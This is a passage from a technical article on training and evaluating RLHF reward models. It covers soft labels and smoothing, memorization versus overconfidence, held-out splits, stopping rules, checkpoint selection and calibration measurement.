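Later rounds depend on how fast the scores and labels move. For pairs with many comparisons, the scores can reach the observed vote share before the labels change much, while for rare pairs the labels approach 0.5 before the scores move far. Zhu and colleagues prove that all scores become equal if training continues long enough, but their proof uses one shared confidence value for all comparisons of the same two responses, whichever won. Their printed algorithm gives each comparison its own label, and the scores and labels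 stop changing once each label equals the model's prediction, whatever that prediction is.

For a single pair and small steps, the printed algorithm settles at the score difference d that solves

d = K(p − σ(d))

where p is the share of labels for A, and K is the speed of the scores relative to the speed of the labels. K grows with the number of comparisons. At K = 10, a 75–25 split leads to a stated probability of 68%, and a unanimous pair to 84%. Like uniform smoothing, the method gives unanimous pairs a finite margin and makes the model underconfident where labellers disagree, but the effect fades as comparisons accumulate.

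In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, the plain method's loss on all pairs rose during training, while the loss with revised labels fell until it levelled off. This was a single random run. The language model experiments used HH conversations labelled by a six-billion-parameter gold reward model to train reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters. The plain method began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, whereas the held-out loss with revised labels kept falling.

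They then took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method and trained a policy against it. With the plain reward model, the gold reward began to fall after a few thousand steps, but it kept rising with the other. The policies also differed clearly on a dataset of Reddit summaries, although the plain reward model's accuracy had hardly dropped. Held-out loss penalizes both overconfidence and ranking errors without separating the two. The paper doesn't report a direct check of calibration, which the gold model's probabilities would have allowed.

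### Soft labels and smoothing in later models

Cohere used soft labels on a much larger scale for *Command A*. Because its reward models collapsed on a second pass over the same data, it trained them in two stages on different pairs. The first stage used about four million lower-quality pairs, with new labels from an ensemble of reward models. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs, whose labels came from one of three sources:

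- the strength of the human preference
- an ensemble, with pairs moved to the first stage if it contradicted the annotators
- a constant, 0.999 for gold-standard pairs and 0.5 for gold-standard ties

A label of 0.999 allows a margin of 6.91, far more than smoothing with ε = 0.1, and a label of 0.5 sets the target at 0. Cohere can therefore train the model to treat two responses as equally good, whereas uniform smoothing always marks one as better. However, labels from an ensemble are only as well calibrated as the ensemble, so training on them passes on any overconfidence. The resulting model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and 72.3% on RMB, another benchmark of reward models. The report does not compare it with a model trained on ordinary labels, so the contribution of the soft labels is unknown.

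Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested smoothing separately in *GRAM*. GRAM is a generative reward model that reads both responses together and predicts the token "A" or "B" for the better one. The difference between the two tokens' raw scores takes the place of the margin. Because the model doesn't give each response a fixed score, it can fit smoothed targets that no set of such scores could satisfy.

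The table shows accuracy for the three-billion-parameter version. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, so its test set contains familiar kinds of data, whereas RewardBench is new to the model. Ordinary label smoothing presumably spreads ε over the model's whole vocabulary, while GRAM's version divides it only between "A" and "B".

| Fine-tuning | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
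| No smoothing | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| Ordinary smoothing | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| GRAM's smoothing | 70.6% | 83.6% |

The 2.2-point gain on Unified-Feedback is modest for a test set of 1,000 pairs, where each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. But a chance result is less likely because smoothing also added 1.4 points on both test sets for a generative model without GRAM's extra pre-training.

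The best ε depended on the test data. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback peaked at 71.9% with ε around 0.01, and accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1. The researchers chose 0.1 to balance the two. None of the five studies measured calibration, and accuracy is a poor basis for choosing ε if the probabilities matter. On Unified-Feedback, the smaller GRAM model is right about 71% of the time, but smoothing with ε = 0.1 still allows it to assign 90% probability to its preferred response in every pair.

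## Reading the curves: learning, memorization or overconfidence

Learning, memorization and overconfidence all widen the margins on training pairs, but they affect held-out pairs differently. Learning raises held-out accuracy, while memorization raises accuracy only on the training pairs. Overconfidence leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the held-out loss. A developer can often tell them apart by plotting mean margin, accuracy and loss together for both training and held-out pairs.

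The training and held-out curves have to be comparable. A trainer logs training figures batch by batch while the model is still changing, so it is better to score fixed samples of training and held-out pairs with the same saved checkpoint. The loss on both samples needs to be the plain Bradley-Terry loss, even if training used a margin term or label smoothing. With 1,000 held-out pairs, a change of one percentage point in accuracy may be noise.

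A sharp drop in training loss when pairs start repeating is one sign of memorization, and it can be seen without held-out pairs. A model that had learned only general rules would do about as well on the first repeated pairs of the second pass as on the last new pairs of the first. In the PRISM runs by Verhoeven and colleagues, the training loss dropped sharply after every pass.

### Constant accuracy, growing margins

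Suppose a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly throughout a run. All its score differences have the same size d, which grows from 1.1 to 2 and then to 4. Meanwhile, the model fits more and more of its training labels.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of every score difference | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Training accuracy | 76% | 85% | 95% |
| Training mean margin | 0.57 | 1.40 | 3.60 |
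| Training loss | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Held-out accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Held-out mean margin | 0.55 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Held-out loss | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.02 |

All three training curves improve, and the held-out margin nearly quadruples. But the held-out loss ends far above 0.69, the loss from giving every pair even odds. If q is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, this loss is

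log(1 + e^−d) + (1 − q)d

With q at 0.75, each extra unit of d adds 0.25 to the loss through the second term. The first term shrinks as d grows, but it is only 0.29 at d = 1.1, so it can fall by at most 0.29 more. The loss rises above 0.69 when d reaches about 2.4, where the model's predicted probability is 92%.

The run shows both memorization and overconfidence. Training accuracy rose by 19 points without any gain on held-out pairs, which points to memorization. The model also became overconfident, as its score differences grew on the held-out pairs even though it ranked them no more accurately. If the model still ranks the same pairs correctly, dividing its late scores by 3.6 brings the held-out loss back to 0.56.

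Held-out accuracy can stay constant while the model's rankings change. The model may have corrected 5% of the held-out pairs and started to misrank another 5% that it had ranked correctly. A developer can check for this by counting the pairs whose order changes between two checkpoints.

The loss is needed to detect the problem, because a calibrated model can have the same accuracy and mean margin. If such a model is right on 98% of half the pairs and 52% of the other half, it also has an accuracy of 75% and a mean margin of about 1.9, but its loss is only 0.39.

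### What each combination suggests

In every row of this table, the margin on training pairs is rising.

| Held-out accuracy | Held-out margin | Held-out loss | What this suggests | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The model is learning something that carries over to these pairs | Whether it has learned quality or a shortcut that works in both sets |
| Level | Rises | Falls | The scores were too close together and are catching up with the accuracy | Whether the labels or the model limit the accuracy |
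| Level | Rises | Rises | Overconfidence | Whether memorization causes it, and whether a few pairs produce most of the loss |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The ranking is improving, but the scale is growing too fast | How much of the loss a change of scale would remove |
| Level | Level | Level | Memorization that has done no harm so far, if training accuracy keeps rising | Whether the memorized labels are mistakes or rare but valid cases |
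| Falls | Rises or falls | Rises | Memorization is damaging the ranking, often together with overconfidence | How much of the loss comes from ranking and how much from scale |
| Near 50% | Near 0 | 0.69 or more | The model has memorized its training pairs and learned almost nothing else | Whether the labels contain any pattern to learn |

Accuracy and loss can rise together, as Soudry and colleagues' theorem leads one to expect. When they do, which checkpoint to keep depends on whether the developer needs the ranking or the probabilities.

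### The distribution behind the mean

A histogram of held-out margins can show overconfidence directly. If a model is calibrated, margins near +2 should be about 7 times as common as margins near −2, rising to about 20 times at ±3 and about 55 times at ±4. At the late checkpoint in the example, margins of +4 are only three times as common as margins of −4.

The negative tail, the quarter of held-out pairs that the model ranks wrongly, also accounts for most of the loss, with 62% at the early checkpoint and 99% at the late one. Reading a few dozen of these pairs is a quick way to find out whether the labels are wrong or the model is relying on a shortcut.

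Margins between equally good answers should be small. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 102 prompts that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The best model overall scored 81 out of 100 on this part, less than several models with lower totals. The test can detect arbitrary preferences between good answers, but it can't detect overconfidence because it compares margins only with each other, and tripling all the scores would not change the result.

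### What reward models memorize

Held-out curves show how much a model memorizes on average but not which pairs it memorizes. To identify them, Verhoeven and colleagues compute each pair's counterfactual memorization, which is its mean probability when it is in the training set minus its mean probability when it is left out. They trace the idea to a 2020 paper by Vitaly Feldman. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 in training and 0.90 out of it scores 0.05, so training on it made little difference. A pair with 0.95 and 0.30 scores 0.65. The measure is insensitive to growth in margins that are already large. If training on a pair raises its margin from 3 to 6, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.998.

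PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, who rated responses from a pool of 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The English part of Community used in the study has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, who picked the best of four responses from a single model. Each of the 25 training subsets left out some users entirely, so no model could learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other choices.

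Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes, although held-out accuracy was best after one. By the end it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. They then described each pair by the differences between its two responses, such as length, tone and whether each did what the user asked, and by information about the users and models. A small neural network using these features explained 39% of the variation in memorization for PRISM and about a third for Community.

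Verhoeven and colleagues call memorization misallocated because it is concentrated on easy pairs, whereas an ideal model would use general rules for those pairs and memorize only difficult ones.

However, part of the PRISM result may follow from arithmetic. If a reward model memorizes that a user ranked four responses in the order A, B, C, D, the margin between A and D is the sum of the three margins between neighbours. The pair the user rated furthest apart therefore has the widest margin. The PRISM loss also included a margin term of up to 1 for such pairs.

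The evidence from Community doesn't involve that margin term, but it has a different weakness. Its users gave no ratings, so Verhoeven and colleagues used the choices of different users who saw the same prompt to estimate how far apart two responses were. Only about 2% of conversations started from a ready-made prompt.

On PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote each response contributed more to the predictions than the user's ratings did. The reward models gave some language models consistently higher scores, in much the same order as the users did. They did poorly on unseen pairs in which a usually popular language model's response lost, and had to memorize such pairs in training. Knowing which language model wrote a response is useful because some are better than others, but it doesn't help with one that is missing from the training data.

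Recruitment had a similar effect on Community. Memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in their English or their topics, and the reward model received no information about education. They conclude that the model picked up education level from prompts and choices. Another possible explanation is that these users' choices were harder to predict, so a model could fit them only by memorizing.

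On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on simple cues. They did well when the chosen response was longer or more complex and worse when it was shorter. The most memorized PRISM pairs often had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. The models also readily favoured responses that complied with the request, and they had to memorize cases where the user preferred a refusal. Pairs that received middling probabilities whether or not the model had trained on them often concerned controversial political topics, where a middling probability is correct if users disagree.

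The results are more reliable for groups of pairs than for single pairs, because each pair was absent from only five runs. If a pair's probability typically varies by 0.2 between runs, its memorization score has a standard error of 0.1. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here about 2% of the model's total. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that such methods memorize less than full training, so a fully trained reward model may memorize more. The regression finds only associations, so researchers would have to change length or the response model and train again to show that either causes memorization.

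### Cheaper maps of the training pairs

Few developers can afford 25 training runs. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues had earlier mapped preference data with a single run per dataset. They trained reward models for five passes, recorded each training pair's margin in every pass after the first, and plotted the mean of each pair's margins against their variance. They adapted the method from dataset cartography (Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020).

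The three datasets were human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and synthetic dialogues. Most margins stayed close to zero, so even after five passes these models had not firmly fit most of their labels.

Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by mean margin and checked how often the chosen response was the longer one. It was longer in only 56% to 63% of pairs across whole datasets, but the share rose steadily with the margin. In the overwhelming majority of pairs with strongly negative margins, the rejected response was longer and the model scored it much higher than the chosen one. The researchers suggest that the model learns to favour length from a small set of easy pairs, and that this causes errors on other pairs.

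Removing the easy pairs was a poor remedy. Training on roughly half of the WebGPT data, keeping pairs with low margins, reduced the correlation between length and score only from 0.72 to 0.67 and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 58.8%. On the Stack Exchange data, the correlation fell further, from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points.

The map takes little compute because it covers only pairs the model is training on. This is also its main weakness, because a large margin on a training pair may come from a general rule or a memorized label, and the map cannot separate them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found a compromise for DPO. They split the data in half at random three times and trained a model on each half. These six runs give every pair three losses from models that never trained on it.

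Their ranking of pairs by this loss closely matched the order in which models learn them, with a correlation of about 0.93. They count a held-out pair as learned once its margin stays above 0.4 for the rest of training. For 300 test pairs, the order was similar across 40 runs with different models and training subsets. Difficulty therefore depends largely on the pair, but also partly on the model. The best share of data to train on was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

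Dropping the hardest pairs improved the resulting policies. Label errors seem unlikely to explain the improvement, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours pairs with small margins, on the grounds that the model has the most left to learn from them. Both approaches avoid pairs with strongly negative margins, but they treat easy pairs differently.

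*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of a data map but doesn't use training dynamics. It plots each prompt by the average quality of its responses and how much that quality varies, as scored by an AI judge, a reward model or similarity to a reference answer. Training on the third of UltraFeedback with consistently good responses matched or beat training on the full dataset in several tests, whereas the third with the widest quality gaps usually did worse. The map also helps find suspicious labels that contradict the scores. Because it describes only the responses, it doesn't show what a particular reward model has learned or memorized.

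*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returns to measuring the model during training. It edits surface features of the chosen response, such as formatting or wordiness, while trying to preserve its content. If the edit changes the margin a lot or reverses the preference, the method gives the pair less weight in the loss. With a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1%, and on its hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0%. Measuring sensitivity to these edits before training instead lowered overall accuracy to 66.4%, because the model had not yet developed its shortcuts.

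A developer can use the same edits only as a diagnostic. The developer should then divide the change in margin by the typical size of the model's margins, since tripling all scores also triples the change. Liu and colleagues use the raw change, and a change of 0.9 is enough to reduce a pair's weight to the minimum. Their method may therefore penalize large scores as well as shortcuts as the scale grows during training.

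### How to split the held-out data

A random split can make a shortcut look like learning. Suppose every pair contains one response from model X, which labellers choose 80% of the time. A reward model could score X's response 1.39 higher than the other based on style alone. On random held-out pairs, its accuracy would be 80% and its loss 0.50, and it would be perfectly calibrated. On pairs from two new models, X's style may not predict quality. If it doesn't, and the score differences stay at 1.39, accuracy falls to 50% and the loss rises to 0.92.

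*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind, in which the type of prompt completely determined the user's objective in the training data. The reward models did well on unseen examples that followed the same rule, but their accuracy fell to just below 55% on examples that broke it. Including some exceptions in the training data helped.

Random splits can also leak information when each prompt has several responses. If A beats B and B beats C in the training set, the model can infer the held-out comparison of A and C. All pairs from a prompt and its near-duplicates should therefore be on the same side of the split. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and split the rest by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared on both sides.

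New prompts test whether the model can handle unfamiliar requests. RewardBench 2 consists mostly of previously unused prompts from real users, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Much of this drop may come from the best-of-four format, in which the model must rank the right answer above three wrong ones. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scores 93.8% on the old benchmark and 75.8% on the new one. If it had an independent 93.8% chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one, it would pick the right answer 82.5% of the time, so the format could explain about 11 of the 18 points.

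Responses from new models are often a harder test than new prompts, as Hong and colleagues found with UltraFeedback. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports the same difference for English prompts and summaries translated into French, Spanish and German.

| What was translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
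|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The model became less accurate and more miscalibrated on translated responses. The experiment tested only one reward model, and translation is an extreme change, but developers face a milder one whenever a new language model writes the responses. *CHARM: Calibrating Reward Models With Chatbot Arena Scores* (2025), unrelated to the role-playing model of the same name, found that popular reward models scored some language models higher than human users' preferences justified.

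Holding out a response model means removing every pair that contains one of its responses. If 21 models appear equally often and each pair compares two of them, this removes about a tenth of the data.

Evaluating the model on labels from new annotators tests whether it has learned preferences that other people share. Splitting the data by customer provides this test only if the customers also provide the labels, as they do in PRISM. For InstructGPT, hired labellers judged responses to the customers' prompts, so testing on new annotators requires holding out some labellers as well.

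A held-out set from the same sources as the training data is worth keeping for comparison. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared separately trained reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces. The separate model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, which is practically a tie, but in more than 90% of experiments on other datasets.

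Accuracy may drop on new sources because the model relied on a shortcut or because the new pairs are harder. To find out which, a developer can split the pairs from a new response model in half, train two reward models, one with the first half included and one without, and have both rank the second half. If they do equally badly, the pairs are probably hard. If the model that trained on the new source does much better, the other one had learned rules that depended on the old sources.

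## When to stop training

The usual advice is to train a reward model for one pass over the preference pairs. Malik and colleagues found in 2025 that a second pass sometimes raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, but other developers report rapid overfitting as soon as pairs repeat. The best number of passes depends on the learning rate, how many pairs share a response, and what the developer measures.

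### Public evidence on the number of passes

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the six-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model on human rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. They stopped after one pass through the data because further passes quickly overfit the model and clearly worsened its held-out loss. The learning rate mattered much less, since changing it by up to 50% gave similar results.

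Cohere's reward models collapsed when trained for a second pass over the same pairs, so Cohere continued training on new pairs instead. *Command A* gives no figures for the collapse. The second stage, on the new pairs, also had a lower peak learning rate (0.000003, down from 0.00004 in the first), so each update moved the model much less.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score responses while preserving their ability to generate text. They used LoRA and set aside 1% of the training pairs to choose the number of passes. The loss on those pairs levelled off during the second pass and did not improve in the third, so they chose two. When they trained all the weights, they made only one pass because they considered full training more prone to overfitting.

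In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with seven million to 1.3 billion parameters for five passes over preference pairs for 46,000 prompts. The models reached held-out accuracies of 60% to 75%. Singhal and colleagues also trained for several passes, and most of their training margins stayed near zero, so repetition does not always lead to heavy memorization. But we can't tell from a long run alone whether a shorter one would have been better.

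| Source | Model | Training pairs | Effect of more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6 billion parameters, presumably full training | Human rankings for 33,000 prompts | Held-out loss soon worsened after one pass |
| *Command A* | Size not given | 4 million, then 350,000 | Performance collapsed on a second pass |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | 1 billion, LoRA | 58,000 and 137,000 human choices | Held-out accuracy was best after one pass |
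| Yang and colleagues | 2 and 7 billion, LoRA | Up to 400,000 from many sources | Held-out loss levelled off in the second pass |
| Malik and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion, presumably full training | 270,000 AI-labelled, or 80,000 from existing datasets | Accuracy often rose in the second pass, but fell at a high learning rate |

### Hidden repeats within one pass

When preference pairs are built from rankings, the same response appears in several pairs, so the reward model sees it several times in a single pass, up to eight times in InstructGPT's data. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfit before the first pass ended.

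For example, the top-ranked response is the chosen response in all eight of its pairs, so after a few updates the model can recognise its text and lower the loss on the remaining pairs without comparing the two responses. The model can do the same with the bottom-ranked response, which is rejected in all eight of its pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and the training program computes the loss on all 36 pairs from those scores and makes a single update, so each response affects only one update per pass. If the nine scores start out equal, the loss pushes the top response's score up most and the bottom one's down most. It doesn't push the fifth, which wins four pairs and loses four.

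This change improved both held-out accuracy and held-out loss. It also saved computation, because the model scores each of a prompt's nine responses once, instead of scoring 72 responses across 36 separate pairs. The loss for each prompt is divided by its number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses counts as much as one with four. In a shuffled dataset, the prompt with nine responses would count six times as much.

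Batching all of a prompt's comparisons together removes repeats within a pass, but InstructGPT's results show that a second pass can still overfit. Hidden repeats therefore explain why a single pass can overfit, but not why developers disagree about whether to make a second. If a training library treats every pair separately, drawing one random pair per prompt can give a similar benefit, though it leaves out most of the comparisons.

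### The RewardBench 2 sweep

For training with one pass over the data, Malik and colleagues cite InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant, Llama 2, UltraFeedback, *Iterative Data Smoothing* and HelpSteer2. For two or more passes, they cite Skywork's first reward models, a model by Dorka that predicts a distribution of rewards, *OffsetBias*, and HelpSteer2 again. They note that the recent multi-pass projects do not explain which comparisons led to their choice.

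Their own sweep compared one, two and three passes over the training data. Most runs started from an eight-billion-parameter Tulu model fine-tuned on example answers, and one set started from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Tulu preference data contains 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data contains 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the average score on RewardBench 2.

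| Starting model and data | Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

The second pass raised the average score in four of the five rows. Each average has a sampling error of a little over one point, and two models trained with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. The gains of 0.3 and 1.1 points in the last two rows could therefore be due to chance, but the gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points are less likely to be. A third pass never beat the second, so Malik and colleagues dropped it from later experiments. Eight of the 18 best models, one for each combination of starting model and data, had trained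 for two passes.

The learning rate mattered at least as much as the number of passes. Three passes at 0.000001 and one pass at 0.000003 gave the same score, 60.0. The learning rate multiplied by the number of passes roughly measures how far training can move the weights. When the nine runs in the first three rows are ordered by this product, the score rises to a peak at two passes with a rate of 0.000003, then falls steadily. One pass at the highest rate scored lower than every run at the two lower rates, although the model had seen each pair only once.

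In these runs, a second pass may have helped mainly because one pass at a low learning rate was too little training. A developer who finds that two passes beat one should also try a single pass at a higher rate. However, the pattern comes from one model and one dataset. InstructGPT's results also suggest that repetition itself can do harm, since extra passes hurt that model while moderate changes in the learning rate did not.

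### Other explanations for the conflict

Some of the disagreement may arise because Ouyang and colleagues measured held-out loss, while Malik and colleagues measured accuracy. When margins grow too fast, loss can rise while accuracy is still improving. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned language models on example answers. Held-out loss worsened after one pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings, so they trained for 16 passes.

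The choice of measure can't explain all the differences, though. Yang and colleagues also tracked loss, but it did not rise in the second pass, and the accuracy that Verhoeven and colleagues tracked fell after the first pass.

LoRA might make extra passes safer, because a model with fewer trainable weights has less room to memorize. But Verhoeven and colleagues used LoRA, and their models still got worse. Yang and colleagues' LoRA and full training setups differed in batch size and learning rate as well as in the number of trainable weights. With LoRA they used batches of 16 pairs, so a pass over 400,000 pairs would take 25,000 updates. With full training they used batches of 512, so the same pass would take about 780 updates, and the learning rate was five times lower.

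Another of their experiments gives limited support to the idea that restricting training can help. They froze the language model and trained only a small scoring network on top of it. With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model was less accurate than an ordinary one on held-out pairs from the same source (62.2% against 66.1%), but more accurate on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (68.8% against 65.1%). With 400,000 pairs, the ordinary model was more accurate on both. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, and the two models were practically tied on another outside test, so the frozen model's advantage with little data is uncertain.

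AI labels could also make repeated passes over the data less harmful. If labellers split 75 to 25, a quarter of the labels go against the majority, and a model that memorizes them learns exceptions that don't carry over to new pairs. If a single AI judge would make the same choice 98% of the time, only one label in fifty is such an exception. In the RewardBench 2 sweep, the largest gains from a second pass came with GPT-4o's labels, but the Qwen model gained almost nothing from a second pass over the same labels.

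*Command A* is a possible counterexample. Cohere had an ensemble of reward models relabel its four million pairs, which should have made the labels more consistent. Cohere still warns of collapse on a second training pass, but doesn't say which data it occurred on. A proper test would have people and an AI judge each label the same pairs, then vary only the number of passes.

Zhu and colleagues' theorem about a single gradient step is a reason to stop early when some responses have few comparisons, but it is little help in deciding whether to stop after one pass or two.

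### Four stopping rules

Instead of fixing the number of passes in advance, a developer can save checkpoints during training and choose among them. Four rules are common or easy to apply:

- **Lowest held-out loss** keeps the checkpoint with the smallest plain Bradley-Terry loss.
- **Highest held-out accuracy** keeps the one that ranks the most pairs correctly.
- **Best result on new response models** uses only pairs written by language models that are absent from the training data.
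- **Patience** ends the run when the held-out loss has failed to improve at a set number of evaluations in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint so far.

Each of these rules can give a different stopping point. In the following hypothetical run, all score differences at a given checkpoint have the same size, as in the earlier examples.

| Checkpoint | Size of score differences | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss | Accuracy on new response models |
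|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 70% | 0.617 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 72% | 0.593 | 66% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 72% | 0.605 | 68% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 75% | 0.570 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 76% | 0.633 | 65% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 75% | 0.799 | 63% |

With a patience of one evaluation, training ends at checkpoint 3, where the loss has risen slightly, and the developer keeps checkpoint 2. The lowest loss is at checkpoint 4, the highest accuracy at checkpoint 5, and the best result on new response models at checkpoint 3. With a patience of two, training would have continued past the small rise and the developer would have kept checkpoint 4.

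Checkpoint 5 has a high loss only because its scores are too far apart. At its accuracy of 76%, the loss is lowest when scores differ by 1.15. Dividing its scores by a temperature of 1.9 therefore lowers the loss from 0.633 to 0.551, while checkpoint 4 reaches 0.562 at best after rescaling. A developer who plans to correct the scale after training should compare losses after rescaling. Otherwise the rule will reject a checkpoint with a better ranking for an error that is easy to fix. The developer should fit the temperature on one part of the held-out pairs and compare losses on another.

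The intended use can determine which checkpoint to keep. A developer who needs to use the probabilities without adjusting them should prefer the one with the lowest loss. If the model only has to rank responses similar to those in the training data, the most accurate checkpoint is suitable. For reinforcement learning, performance on responses from new models is more relevant, because the policy will gradually write responses unlike any in the training set. The checkpoint that does best on this test may have mediocre results on the ordinary held-out pairs, as checkpoint 3 does.

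Small differences in accuracy between checkpoints are often noise. With 2,000 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about one point. Comparing checkpoints on the same pairs is more precise. If two checkpoints disagree on only 5% of the pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about half a point. The best of many checkpoints also tends to look better than it is, so its final accuracy should be measured on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

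If the model overfits as soon as pairs repeat, a developer who evaluates only at the end of each pass will miss the change, so it makes sense to evaluate several times per pass and once just before the second begins. A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from the final model of a shorter run, because most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, and a model halfway through a two-pass run is still training at a fairly high rate. If the best checkpoint comes at the end of the first pass, it is worth training again with a schedule that ends there.

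### Choosing a checkpoint for a policy

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss doesn't guarantee a reward model that is safe to optimize against. Zhu and colleagues chose their plain reward model this way, and the policy's gold reward still began to fall.

Accuracy predicts a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, so stopping training when accuracy is highest is reasonable for this use.

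With PPO, accuracy was much less informative. Nine of the reward models shared the policy's model family and had trained on similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the resulting policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before PPO. Two of them had trained at the highest learning rate, one for a single pass and the other for three:

| Passes at a learning rate of 0.00002 | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
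|---|---|---|---|
| One | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Three | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The extra passes clearly hurt the reward model's ranking but barely affected the policy. However, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so their scores would leave out any deterioration that followed an early improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that overtrained reward models are harmless.

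The starting model made a larger difference than the number of passes. Three reward models built on Llama's instruction-tuned model scored between 69.4 and 72.9 on the benchmark, higher than the other nine, but the Tulu policies trained against them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. A developer who chose a reward model by benchmark accuracy alone would have picked one of these three.

Held-out pairs can miss such problems because they usually come from before reinforcement learning, and loss on them can't measure errors that appear only after the policy has changed. Coste and colleagues generated their preference pairs with the fine-tuned model that the policy starts from. They trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained policies to maximize each group's average score. With clean labels, the five models' scores for the policy's responses varied little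 at first, but the variance almost tripled during PPO. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times.

To compare checkpoints on data closer to their real use, a developer can briefly train a policy against one candidate, collect a few hundred pairs of the policy's responses, have people label them, and test all the candidates on these pairs. If two still look equally good, the developer can briefly train a policy against each and have people or a separate reward model judge the results. This is a more direct test than a small difference in held-out loss.

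## Measuring the calibration of a reward model

Anyone who can run a reward model can measure its calibration, even without access to the training run, because the measurement needs only labelled held-out pairs and the model's scores for them. The right probability for a pair depends on how much labellers agree, so the result applies only to the kinds of pairs and labellers in the held-out set.

### From scores to a reliability diagram

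1. Collect pairs that played no part in training the model or choosing the checkpoint.
2. Score both responses in each pair and take the absolute difference d. The model favours the higher-scoring response with a stated probability of σ(d), which is at least 0.5.
3. Record a 1 if the labeller chose the favoured response and a 0 if not.
4. Sort the pairs into bins by stated probability, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin, compute the mean stated probability and the share of 1s.
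5. Plot the share of 1s against the mean stated probability.

This plot is a reliability diagram. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence.

Each label should come from a single labeller if the model is meant to predict the next labeller's choice. A model calibrated for individual labellers will look underconfident when tested against majority votes.

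### Three measures and what they miss

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the pairs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |stated_b − observed_b|

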